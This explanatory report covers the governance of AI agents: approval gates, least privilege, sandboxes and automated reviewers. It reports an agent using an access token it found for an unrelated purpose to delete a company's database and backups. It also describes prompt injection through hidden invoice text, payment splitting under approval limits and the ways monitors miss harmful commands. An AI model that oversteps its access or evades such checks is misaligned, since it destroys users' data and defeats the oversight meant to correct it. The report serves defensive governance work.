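# Governance practices for AI agents: human oversight, least disruptive defaults, explainability and non-repudiation

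## What are AI agents, and what should their governance prevent?

An AI agent is a system that uses artificial intelligence to pursue a goal over several steps with software tools and limited direct supervision. An agent asked to book a trip, for example, searches for flights, compares prices, fills in the forms and pays, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. Since agents act on other systems, their mistakes change records, move money or delete data, often before anyone has checked their work. Governance of AI agents is the set of rules, technical limits and records that people use to keep such mistakes rare, contain them and determine who is responsible for them.

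Four practices recur in the governance of AI agents. Human oversight means that a person approves an agent's actions, watches them or can stop them. A least disruptive default means that when instructions leave a choice open, the agent takes the action that achieves the goal with the smallest unrequested effect. Explainability means that people can find out and understand why an agent did what it did. Non-repudiation, a term from computer security, means having evidence strong enough that a party cannot credibly deny having authorised or performed an action.

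### Agents and the people around them

There is no settled boundary between ordinary software and agents, as Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues treat the difference as a matter of degree in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper OpenAI published in December 2023. They define "agenticness" as how far a system can "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision". It has four components: the complexity of the goal, the complexity of the environment, adaptability to the unexpected, and independent execution, which is how reliably the system operates without human help.

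A company might use an agent to handle supplier invoices. The agent reads each emailed invoice, matches it to a purchase order, updates the supplier's record if an address or bank account has changed, and makes the payment. Its goal is fairly simple by human standards. Its environment is more complex because it spans an inbox, an accounting system and a bank. The agent needs adaptability when an invoice arrives without an order number, and its degree of independent execution depends on how many invoices it processes without a clerk's review.

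An agent can score high on these components without being dangerous. IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, which is what its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, which is how freely it can choose the way to reach its goal. If the invoice agent could only read documents and draft a list of payments, the company could leave every judgement to it and risk little more than an incorrect list. If the agent could also instruct the bank, it could send money to the wrong place even while following a rigid procedure.

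Shavit and colleagues distinguish three parties that shape what an agent does. The model developer trains the underlying AI model. The system deployer builds and runs the agent on top of that model by writing its standing instructions, connecting its tools and providing its interface. The user gives the agent its task. One organisation can fill two of these roles, or share one with somebody else. For the invoice agent, the model developer is an AI laboratory, the system deployer might be an accounting software firm or the company's own IT department, and the user is a clerk in accounts. The suppliers and the bank also deal with the agent, though they had no part in setting it up.

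The white paper uses an example to show why the roles matter. A user who does not live in Japan asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, which the user notices too late for a refund. The model developer could have trained a more reliable model, the system deployer could have made purchases wait for approval, the user could have bought the supplies without an agent, and the airline could have required a human buyer. Each party can blame another. Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or legal entity to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm. This requires some agreement on what each party should have done, though how the law divides those duties is a separate question.

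### How an error becomes an event

Most current AI agents are built around a language model, which mainly produces text. To let the model act, the system deployer's software gives it a list of tools and a format for requesting them. The model makes a tool call by outputting a request in that format, with the tool's name and inputs. The software carries out the request and returns the result as text, and the model continues from there. A tool call might send an email, run a command or make a payment.

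An error in a tool call takes effect when the receiving system executes the call, whereas an error in a chatbot's answer has no effect until a reader believes it. IMDA's list of possible errors includes calls to tools that do not exist, calls to the wrong tool, and calls to the right tool with the wrong input. A call to a non-existent tool will usually produce only an error message. Wrong input is worse because the request is still well formed. For example, an instruction to pay €14,500 looks as valid to a bank as one to pay €1,450.

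On 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. It did so with a single tool call to PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the deletion took nine seconds, and some rental firms could not find records for customers who were arriving to collect their cars. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* reports that, according to PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, the agent was on a routine task when it ran into mismatched credentials, found an access token (in effect a password for software) stored elsewhere, and used it to delete the data.

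Railway agrees on the essentials. Abdelwahab explains on the company's blog that the request had valid credentials, so Railway's system carried it out as it would a programmer's command. Railway later restored the data, apparently in full according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, and promised new guardrails. The deletion call is therefore well attested, but the agent's reason for making it is much less certain, because it rests on Crane's account and an explanation the agent produced afterwards.

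An agent is more likely to make an error in a longer task. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *n* steps succeed with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% reliability per step, an agent completes a 50-step task without error about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605) and a 100-step task about 37% of the time. If the invoice agent needs five steps per invoice, roughly two in five batches of ten invoices will contain at least one error at this reliability. To complete 50 steps without error 99% of the time, the agent would need a reliability of about 99.98% per step, or one error in some 5,000 steps.

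The formula assumes that errors are independent, which will often be untrue of real agents. Errors may cluster, as when an agent misreads every invoice from one supplier because of its odd layout. More batches are then error-free than the formula predicts, but those with errors contain more of them. An agent may also notice and correct its own mistake at a later step, or one mistake may cause the next. IMDA gives the example of an invented inventory figure that leads a supply chain agent to order far too much or too little stock. The 60% figure is an illustration of the problem, not a forecast for any particular agent.

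The same difficulty affects testing. Shavit and colleagues describe a system deployer who was building an agent to troubleshoot cloud services and tested its information gathering, calculations and reasoning separately. Separate tests show which part is weak, but not whether the parts will work in sequence. To test that, Shavit and colleagues saw few better options than running the whole agent in conditions as close as possible to actual use.

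### Failure, hijacking and misuse

Shavit and colleagues distinguish accidental failures, in which an agent misses its objective or reaches it in a harmful way, from vulnerabilities, which let an attacker take over the agent, and from abuse, in which someone uses the agent for harmful purposes.

An agent that pays invoices can empty a company's bank account through failure, hijacking or misuse. It fails if it misreads a decimal point and overpays. An attacker can hijack it by sending an invoice with white text on a white background, which states that the supplier's bank details have changed and that payment is due today. This is called prompt injection, which means planting text in material that an agent reads to make it follow someone else's instructions. It works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them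 apart. Misuse doesn't require prompt injection, because an employee can create a fictitious supplier and tell the agent to pay it.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A more accurate model makes fewer arithmetic errors, but it will also carry out the fraudulent employee's order more accurately. Asking the user to confirm each payment may catch a misplaced decimal point, but when the user is the thief, the company needs a second person to approve the payment. Shavit and colleagues say that none of their practices covers hijacking or other attacks on agents, though they expected securing agents against attackers to be a significant challenge. The PocketOS deletion was a failure in their sense, since none of the accounts mentions an attacker.

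### Limiting access first

A system deployer cannot foresee every mistake or attack, but it can limit the damage they could do. Least privilege is the principle of giving an agent only the access its current task needs. The invoice agent needs to read invoices and orders, but it does not need to see payroll data or delete a supplier's payment history. The deployer can also cap the amount the agent may pay per payment and per day, and keep its bank access switched off while it is only matching invoices to orders.

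The PocketOS case shows what happens without such limits. By Crane's account, the token the agent found did not restrict what its holder could do. The Indian Express quotes him as writing, "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing." A system prompt is the deployer's standing instructions to the model. A token without permission to delete rules out deletions by its holder, whereas a prompt that forbids them only makes them less likely. IMDA also prefers controls in the surrounding system to controls in the prompt, which an agent may bypass or "forget".

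The case also shows a weakness in least privilege, because nobody had given the agent that token. It was stored on the user's machine. An agent's real access includes everything it can reach, whether or not anyone meant to grant it. A sandbox addresses this by running the agent in an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and systems it can reach. The sandbox needs to restrict both files and networks. A hijacked agent with open network access can send out anything it can read, and one with open access to system files may be able to change the settings that keep the network closed.

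An agent allowed to send email could get around a sandbox by persuading someone outside it to take the forbidden action. Shavit and colleagues doubted in 2023 that existing sandboxes would contain highly capable agents.

Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom gave similar advice on 1 May 2026 in their joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). In its announcement, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency listed risks including gaps in accountability and privilege escalation, in which an agent gains more access than anyone intended (CISA, 2026). According to the trade publication TechInformed, the agencies warn against broad or unrestricted access and recommend starting with low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

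For repetitive tasks, the agencies also suggest considering other solutions instead of an agent that may carry less risk, including dropping processes of little value. Much invoice work is repetitive. When an invoice has an order number and the amounts agree, ordinary software can match the invoice to the order with a fixed rule, leaving only the remaining invoices for the agent.

### Seven practices and ten principles

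Limits on access cannot prevent every wrong action by an AI agent. An agent that pays invoices needs permission to make payments, and a payment within its permissions can still be wrong. The seven practices in the 2023 white paper deal largely with actions that are permitted but may be wrong.

| Practice | What it involves | Corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating suitability for the task | Testing whether the agent does the job reliably in realistic conditions | Groundwork for all four |
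| Constraining the action-space and requiring approval | Ruling out some actions and making others wait for a person | Human oversight |
| Setting default behaviours | Giving the agent cautious, common-sense preferences for gaps in its instructions | Least disruptive defaults |
| Legibility of agent activity | Showing the user the agent's reasoning and a list of its actions | Explainability; the list also helps non-repudiation |
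| Automatic monitoring | Having a second AI system check the agent's reasoning and actions | Human oversight |
| Attributability | Making it possible to trace an agent's actions to an accountable person | Non-repudiation |
| Interruptibility and maintaining control | Making sure that people can shut the agent down cleanly | Human oversight |

The fit is loosest for non-repudiation. Shavit and colleagues propose a unique identifier for each running agent, linked to the user behind it. The bank could use the identifier to see whose agent it is dealing with, but not to prove that this user approved this payment for this amount. The company needs that proof in a dispute.

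The paper offers the seven practices as "building blocks" for later agreement and lists open questions about each, including how to keep people from approving actions without properly reviewing them and how an agent should balance its defaults when they conflict.

After a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, an international group of researchers, AI companies and public bodies drew ten principles from what developers and governments had done or recommended in the meantime. Human oversight, legibility, interruptibility and least privilege are already familiar. Traceable identity means that others can establish which agent acted and for whom, and auditability means that they can reconstruct what it did. Validated deployment makes an agent's release depend on tests that suit its autonomy and the sensitivity of its work. Adversarial resilience addresses hijacking, where Shavit and colleagues had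 left a gap. Multi-agent stability concerns errors that spread between agents, and runtime assurance means checking that an agent in use still behaves as it did when it passed its tests. None of the ten principles is specifically about default behaviour. The group regards its findings as exploratory, and the evidence is much more mature for some principles than for others.

The invoice company could adopt all of this and still get into trouble. Human oversight may fail if a clerk who has approved eighty correct payments since the morning also approves the eighty-first, which goes to an account number that changed overnight. A poor default can also cause harm. Asked to tidy the supplier list, the agent might merge two suppliers with similar names and overwrite the bank details of one, when a note to the clerk would have been enough.

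Explainability fails when the agent pays an invoice that exceeds its order by 12% and, asked why by the finance manager, gives a plausible explanation about a delivery surcharge that played no part in the payment. Non-repudiation fails when €40,000 has gone to a firm that nobody recognises and the manager denies having approved it. The log can't prove otherwise, because the approval it contains came from a login that six people share, and any of them could have edited the log since.

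## Which actions should wait for a person's approval?

An approval gate is a point at which an agent must pause until a person accepts, edits or rejects a proposed action. It suits actions that the agent is permitted to take but that could still do serious harm, such as a payment that might go to the wrong account. Gating every action saves a company little time because a clerk has to read each step of the agent's work, but without any gates the company learns of a wrong payment after the money has gone.

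### Forms of control before an action

IMDA describes a scale of human involvement. At the strictest end, a person approves each action. In the middle, the agent stops for approval at significant steps, such as writing to a database, or only at critical ones, such as a payment above a set amount. At the other end, the agent works alone and people may audit it afterwards.

A person can also approve a plan. The invoice agent might propose paying the fourteen matched invoices that fall due this week and holding three that lack an order number. IMDA suggests letting the reviewer edit such a plan, since a yes or no doesn't let them accept some steps and change others. A plan shows how the steps fit together, but it is based on the information the agent had at the start. If one of the suppliers to be paid turns out to have a new bank account, the clerk will have approved the payment without knowing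 about it.

Plan approval therefore works better with limits the agent cannot exceed. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly cycle, the human resources director sets which employee records the agent may use, which expenses it may accept and the most it may transfer in total. The company's system blocks anything outside those limits.

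In batch review, one person decides on several waiting actions together. This interrupts the clerk less often and lets her compare payments, so she can more easily notice two identical payments to one supplier. But it also makes it easy to approve the whole list without reading it.

It is better to forbid some actions than to have a person approve them. Shavit and colleagues give the control of weapons as an example in OpenAI's 2023 white paper. With a ban, nobody has to review each request, but the agent also can't take the action when it would have been right, so a ban fits best where the agent's job never requires the action.

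The white paper also proposes that an agent should periodically "time out" until a person reviews and reauthorises it. This keeps an agent from running far longer than anyone intended, even if it never takes an action that needs approval. The invoice company could reauthorise its agent every Monday, and the agent would stop if nobody did.

### Singapore's four triggers

Version 1.5 of IMDA's framework, published in May 2026 and updated in June, gives four kinds of situation in which an organisation might require approval:

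- **High stakes:** the agent would edit sensitive data, make a final decision in a field such as healthcare or law, or do something that could make the organisation liable.
- **Irreversibility:** the agent would permanently delete data, send a message or make a payment.
- **Unusual behaviour:** the agent enters a system outside the scope of its work, or chooses a delivery route twice as long as the median.
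- **Limits set by the user:** the user wants to approve, for example, all purchases above a certain amount.

The PocketOS deletion would have met at least two of these conditions. It destroyed data, and by the founder's account the agent used a token unrelated to its task.

Some triggers are easier to turn into software than others. A deployer can usually decide in advance that deleting a database is irreversible and require approval for the tool that does it. Detecting unusual behaviour requires a record of usual behaviour, which a newly installed agent does not have. Until it does, the deployer has to list what counts as unusual, such as a payment to an account the company has never used.

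Irreversibility is also harder to judge than it looks. IMDA points out that a change may be difficult to undo if it creates obligations, as when an agent enters into a contract. A change can also become harder to undo with time. A clerk can restore a supplier's old bank details in seconds, but once the company has paid the new account, restoring them does not bring the money back.

Applied literally, the irreversibility trigger would require a person to approve every payment the invoice agent makes. IMDA offers the four triggers as examples, so a company can exempt small, routine payments. The company has to decide what counts as small and routine, and the framework gives no figures.

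### What happens at the gate

Suppose the invoice agent requests a payment of €14,500. The deployer's software checks the request against its approval rules before anything reaches the bank. In LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, the developer writes these rules as a list of tools. An example in the LangChain documentation lets an agent read data without approval but makes file writing and database commands wait. The developer can also add a condition that checks the details of each call, as LangChain's *Human in the loop* explains. A payment of €90 could then go through immediately, while one of €14,500 would wait for approval.

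IMDA and LangChain differ on how to handle actions that no rule covers. IMDA recommends refusing new kinds of action for which the organisation has no approval policy. LangChain's software pauses a call for approval only if it matches a listed entry, so a tool that a developer adds but forgets to list will run without approval.

When an action matches a rule that requires approval, the agent pauses. The software has to save the agent's state, because the reviewer may answer in ten seconds or the next morning. IMDA advises denying the action if the reviewers can't be reached. Otherwise, a thief could get a fake invoice paid by sending it late on a Friday, when the reviewers may be away.

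The reviewer then needs to see the exact inputs and enough context to judge them. For a payment, the inputs are the amount and the account number, and the context includes the matching order and any recent change to the supplier's account. IMDA wants requests to be short and to state the risk, since few people can find the important line in a long log. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy adds a plain-language explanation to complicated commands. For a database backup, the engineer reads that the command will save a compressed copy in a certain folder and leave the original unchanged. Such an explanation should appear beside the command and not replace it, because the computer will run the command even if the explanation is wrong.

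Who reviews an action matters as much as what the reviewer is shown. IMDA warns that people who have an agent write software for them may lack the expertise to judge the code. To guard against fraud, someone other than the person who gave the agent its task should also approve any large payment.

The reviewer accepts, edits or rejects the call, and the software records the decision with the reviewer's name, the time and the full call. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests a written justification. If the company expects disputes, it may also want the reviewer to sign the approval cryptographically.

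An approval should allow one action, once, and expire if the agent does not use it soon. Products are often less strict. In Tencent's CodeBuddy, permission to edit files lasts for a session, while permission to run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) can be permanent for a project or a command. To compensate, CodeBuddy checks approved commands for suspicious changes. For example, if an engineer has approved a command that downloads a page of documentation, and the agent later adds a second instruction that writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can prompt the engineer for approval again.

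### Why approval must cover the exact inputs

Suppose the clerk's screen asks only whether to pay a certain supplier's invoice, and the agent writes the payment call after she agrees. She has approved only a description of the payment. The language model that then generates the call to the bank may get the amount wrong or use an account number that an attacker planted in the email.

The software can prevent this by saving the call the reviewer saw and executing that copy. Alternatively, it can compare the final call with the approved one and stop if any input differs. A company might allow harmless differences, such as a corrected typo in the payment reference, but not changes to the account, amount or currency.

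If someone edits a call during review, the new call needs to be checked again. AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* describes an agent that books holidays. An employee with five days of leave asks for three, and the agent confirms that the balance is sufficient. The employee then changes the request to 100 days on the review form. The agent checked the balance only for three days, so the application has to reject the new figure. LangChain's example avoids this problem for database commands by letting the reviewer accept or reject them but not edit them.

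An approval can become outdated even when the payment details stay the same. After someone approves a payment on Monday, the company may cancel the order on Tuesday, or a colleague may pay the invoice by hand. The agent would then release a payment that nobody wants. An expiry date on the approval limits this risk. Making each approval valid for only one payment guards against paying the supplier twice if the bank's reply gets lost and the agent tries again.

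### Three product designs

OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser by looking at the screen and clicking, in January 2025. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes how the company sorted tasks and actions by the harm they could do and the ease of undoing it, and then assigned different controls:

| Control | Where Operator used it | What the user had to do |
|---|---|---|
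| Confirmation | Purchases, emails, deleting calendar events | Approve the final step |
| Watch mode | Sensitive sites such as email | Stay active on the page, or the agent paused |
| Takeover | Entering passwords and payment details | Type them in personally |
| Refusal | Banking transactions, share trading, high-stakes decisions | Do the task without the agent |

OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* describes the takeover control and gives deciding on a job application as an example of a task that Operator should decline. Other companies set different limits. For example, the recruitment agents in IMDA's case study of X0PA rank candidates but leave shortlisting and the final choice to people.

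OpenAI first ran Operator's model without safeguards on 100 typical requests and found 13 errors. Eight were easy to reverse within minutes. The other five were irreversible or potentially severe to some degree, and included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. The sample is small, but it shows why ordinary tasks need approval steps.

OpenAI's Operator relied on its model's training to ask for confirmation. On a test set of 607 tasks, the model asked in 92% of the cases that needed confirmation and went ahead without asking in the rest. For a later model behind Operator, OpenAI reported 94% overall and 100% for the financial transactions in the test. Operator also refused only 94% of the tasks it should have declined.

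OpenAI also estimates that confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. If the 92% figure held for the same tasks, users would have had to stop about 98% of the mistakes they were asked to approve (0.90 ÷ 0.92). That is a lot to expect of people, and separate evidence is needed to establish what share of harmful actions reviewers catch.

Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents on Amazon's cloud, lets developers mark the functions that need user confirmation. The user sees the proposed inputs, then confirms or rejects the action. In one example, the agent can check an employee's leave balance automatically but must wait for confirmation before booking, changing or cancelling leave. A second option, return of control, sends the proposed function call to the developer's application, where the user can edit the values. The application then carries out the action instead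 of the agent. This option takes more work to build and makes the application responsible for the final checks.

AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function* also recommends confirmation as a defence against prompt injection. This can only work if the person approving the action can see the effect of the injected text. A clerk approving a payment who sees the supplier's name and the amount, but not the new account number, has no reason to object.

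Both options belong to a product that AWS is winding down. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode*, the service closed to new customers on 30 July 2026, and AWS directs them to a successor, Bedrock AgentCore. In 2026 AWS connected AgentCore to its workflow tool, Step Functions, so that developers can require human approval before or after an agent's run. These approval steps cannot stop a single bad call during the run.

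According to LangChain's *HumanInTheLoopMiddleware*, its current software lets a reviewer approve, edit or reject a call, or respond to the agent with an answer. When the reviewer edits a call, the software by default tells the model that a person replaced it, since the model might otherwise continue as though its original request had gone through. If the model requests several calls that need approval in one turn, the reviewer normally gets them as a single batch. The software matches decisions to calls by their position in the list, so a developer who re-sorts the calls on screen, for example by payment amount, must restore the original order before sending the decisions back. The developer can also choose a separate pause for each call.

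The important difference between these products is whether the approval gate depends on the agent's own judgement. Operator's model had to recognise that an action needed confirmation. In Bedrock Agents and LangChain, ordinary software stops every call that matches a rule, however confident the model is. Software gates fail when a rule is missing or too narrow, but a deployer can check for this by reading the rules. A model trained to ask for confirmation can do so even on websites that no developer has listed. Operator needed this more than an agent with six known tools would, because it could visit almost any site.

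### Harm from a sequence of actions

Suppose on Monday the invoice agent changes a supplier's bank details to match a forged invoice that arrived by email. On Tuesday it pays that supplier €450, which is below the approval limit. Updating a record and making a small payment are both routine, but together they send the money to whoever forged the invoice.

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that many violations come from a sequence of actions rather than a single one. In their example, an agent reads a database and then sends an email outside the organisation. Each step is harmless alone, but together they may leak confidential data. Ordinary access control cannot detect this because it only checks whether the agent may send email.

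Their proposal is to check each proposed action against what has already happened. Every rule *j* is a function:

*πⱼ(A, P, s\*, Σ)* → a number between 0 and 1

*A* is the agent's identity and registered details. *P* is the path, which is the steps the agent has completed in this task, with their inputs and results. *s\** is the action it proposes next. *Σ* (sigma) holds facts shared across all the organisation's agents and tasks. The result is the probability that the action would violate the rule, from 0 (no violation) to 1 (certain violation). Identical inputs always give the same result, so an auditor can repeat the calculation later.

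For the invoice agent, one such rule could be:

Under this approval rule, the agent waits for a person's approval only when it is about to pay a supplier whose bank details changed in the last 30 days and nobody has confirmed the change with the supplier.

On Tuesday, *P* contains nothing suspicious because the change happened in Monday's task. The rule works only if *Σ* includes Monday's change. It then returns 1, and the software can hold the €450 payment for a person's approval even though the amount is small.

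When several rules apply, Kaptein and colleagues combine them into one score:

*v* = 1 − (1 − *π₁*)(1 − *π₂*)…(1 − *πₙ*)

Two rules that return 0.3 and 0.2 give a score of 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44. Depending on the score, the software lets the action pass, pauses it for a correction or human approval, or blocks it and ends the task. Because the formula treats the rules as independent, twenty rules that each return only 0.05 give a score of about 0.64, so the software may stop an action that no single rule would have stopped. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge this problem and have no solution yet. They expect most rules in practice to be simple yes-or-no conditions, as in the invoice example.

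One of their sample rules blocks a high-risk agent's external actions unless a human approval appears earlier in the path. Because any approval satisfies the rule, a clerk's approval of an email at step 3 would also allow a payment at step 9 that she has never seen. A safer version would require an unexpired, unused approval of the proposed action *s\** itself, with the same inputs.

A human reviewer has a similar difficulty, because the request shows the last action in the sequence and the problem may be in an earlier one. Kaptein and colleagues warn that an attacker can lead an agent to the approval step through a series of innocent-looking actions. The request for Tuesday's payment should therefore show that the account changed on Monday and that the new number came from an email.

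The paper is a conceptual proposal without experiments. It describes an implementation by Kyvvu, a company Kaptein and Khan belong to. The implementation's scores indicate severity, and nobody has yet tested them against actual violation rates. An agent that can write and run code may also hide several actions inside one script, and the rules would apply to that script as a single step.

Someone has to think of a dangerous sequence of actions before writing a rule against it. If a company requires approval for payments above €500, an agent could settle a €900 invoice in two payments of €450. A rule on the total paid to each supplier would catch this, but only if someone had foreseen that an agent might split a payment.

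### Rules for the invoice agent

Dayos, a business software company in Singapore, used a similar process for an agent that handles its internal IT requests. According to IMDA's case study, the company scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether human review was realistic. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, though the user confirms the result. For another 30%, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent may not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

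Dayos treats all requests in the lowest tier as fully reversible, but that tier includes requests for access. An administrator can revoke access that the agent granted by mistake, but the person who received it may already have read confidential files. Dayos audits a sample of these actions only every two weeks. A company should therefore ask whether it can undo the consequences of an action as well as the action.

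For the invoice agent, stakes and reversibility give four combinations. The amounts are illustrative.

| | Easy to reverse | Hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| **Low stakes** | *Match an invoice to an order.* No approval. | *Pay up to €500 to a known account when the invoice and order agree.* No approval up to €2,000 a day in total; a clerk reviews the rest as a batch. |
| **High stakes** | *Change a supplier's bank details.* A clerk approves each change after phoning the supplier on a number already on file. | *Pay more than €500.* A manager who did not assign the task approves the exact amount and account; approval lapses that evening. *Delete payment history.* Forbidden. |

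Changing bank details is in the left-hand column only because the agent cannot pay a new account until the clerk has made her call. Without that hold, the change would be as hard to reverse as the payment that follows it.

IMDA's other two triggers can move an action to a stricter rule. A €450 invoice that exceeds its order by 12% no longer counts as routine, so the manager has to approve it. A user may also lower the €500 limit for a supplier that has sent wrong invoices before, but only the finance department should be able to raise it.

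The daily cap limits how much the company can lose through the one cell that allows payments without prior approval. If someone checks those payments once a week, an error that began on Monday could cost up to €10,000 over five working days. A daily check would reduce that to €2,000 without adding any approval requests.

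## How well do people and software catch harmful actions?

An approval gate prevents harm only if the person reviewing the requests rejects the harmful ones. OpenAI's estimate for its Operator agent implied that users would reject about 98% of the mistaken actions put before them. In experiments published in 2026, people did much worse. Anthropic and OpenAI now offer automated reviewers as an alternative to human approval. An automated reviewer is software, usually a second AI model, that checks an agent's proposed actions and allows or blocks them.

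### A dangerous command among routine ones

The largest experiment comes from Anthropic. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask the user for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares this manual approval with auto mode, an automated reviewer.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval had no consequences because only the prompt's text had changed.

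The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic counted 800 commands that auto mode blocked but testers approved, and 6 that testers rejected but auto mode allowed. The other figures in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester rejected** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
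| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands (937 + 6), or 89.6%. Adding a person to auto mode would have raised the catch rate by 0.6 percentage points, and that person would have had to answer every prompt.

People and software also tended to miss the same commands. Testers rejected 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5.2% (6 of 116) of those it allowed. If their errors had been independent, testers would have rejected about 16 of the 116. Some commands were probably harder for both to recognise as harmful, so the second check helped least with the commands that the first had missed.

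Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This is approval fatigue, the decline in attention when a person has to approve many actions, most of them harmless. Anthropic does not report how many testers reached 50 prompts or whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point. People who click quickly reach 50 prompts sooner, so the decline may partly reflect which testers got that far. Fatigue also can't explain why testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early on.

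If users were no more attentive than these testers, Operator's 92% confirmation rate would stop only about 12.5% of harmful actions (0.92 × 0.136), whereas OpenAI estimates 90%. People spending their own money may check prompts more carefully than testers do, but they would have to be about seven times as likely to notice a mistake for the rate to reach 90%.

### What approval rates can and cannot show

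In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click without reading. The rate alone can't establish that, because most requests are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approves 99.1% of the requests it checks.

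The ways people avoid prompts are better evidence. In June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of internal users allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run any Python program.

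*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the prompt doesn't show what the script will do. Frequent prompts with too little information give people a reason to turn review off.

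Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This may be because a plan appears once, before the work starts, and describes the work in terms the user can compare with what they wanted. Permission prompts rarely describe the work that way. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that most of them show a raw command on a single line, while more informative formats are used for file edits and plans.

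The 39% figure suggests that people engage more with plans, but it does not measure how well they catch harm. A programmer may reject a plan because she prefers another design. Someone would have to plant a harmful step in a plan to find out whether people notice it, as Anthropic did with the permission prompts. Each payment would still need its own check, because a plan can't show what changes after it is approved.

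### How auto mode checks a tool call

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three routes that a tool call can take:

1. Actions that only read or search run without a check, as do actions covered by the user's own narrow rules. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to allow any code.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check. The reasoning is that programmers can inspect and undo them with version control, which is software that records successive versions of a file.
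3. Everything else goes to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block the call. This includes shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.

The classifier works in two passes. In the first, the model decides immediately whether to allow the call, and is instructed to block it when in doubt. If it flags the call, the same model reasons in writing before making the final decision. Most calls clear the first pass, so the slower second pass is rarely needed.

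Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its own staff. The first pass alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5% of them, and the two passes together 0.4%. The second pass also lets more harmful actions through. On 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the first pass alone missed 6.6% and the two together missed 17%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 17% figure runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

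The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and removes the results of tool calls because an attacker's planted instructions would most likely appear there. As a result, the classifier often can't identify where a value came from. If the invoice agent used such a reviewer, the reviewer would receive the account number for a payment, but not the email or supplier record from which the agent had copied it.

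The classifier has more than twenty rules for what to block, covering destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown sources, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. A clear request from the user can justify many of these actions, but by August 2026 Anthropic had added a category that the classifier is designed never to approve, which includes sending code or passwords to an outside destination. To do this, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

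When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or stops if it is running without a person to ask.

Letting the agent continue after a blocked call makes false alarms tolerable. If one tool call in 1,000 is harmful, then among 10,000 calls a classifier with the error rates above would block about 8 of the 10 harmful ones and about 40 harmless ones, so roughly five in six blocks would be mistakes. If each mistake ended the session, users would have good reason to switch the classifier off.

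### OpenAI's reviewer at the edge of the sandbox

OpenAI added a similar reviewer, Auto-review, to its coding agent Codex in April 2026. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, and Auto-review checks only requests to do something outside it. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected 7. After those rejections, Codex found a safer alternative four times and stopped to ask the user three times, whereas manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

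According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, its reviewer, unlike Anthropic's, receives the agent's tool results and the messages the agent has shown the user, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer could therefore trace the invoice agent's account number to an email. But it might also receive any instructions an attacker had planted in that email.

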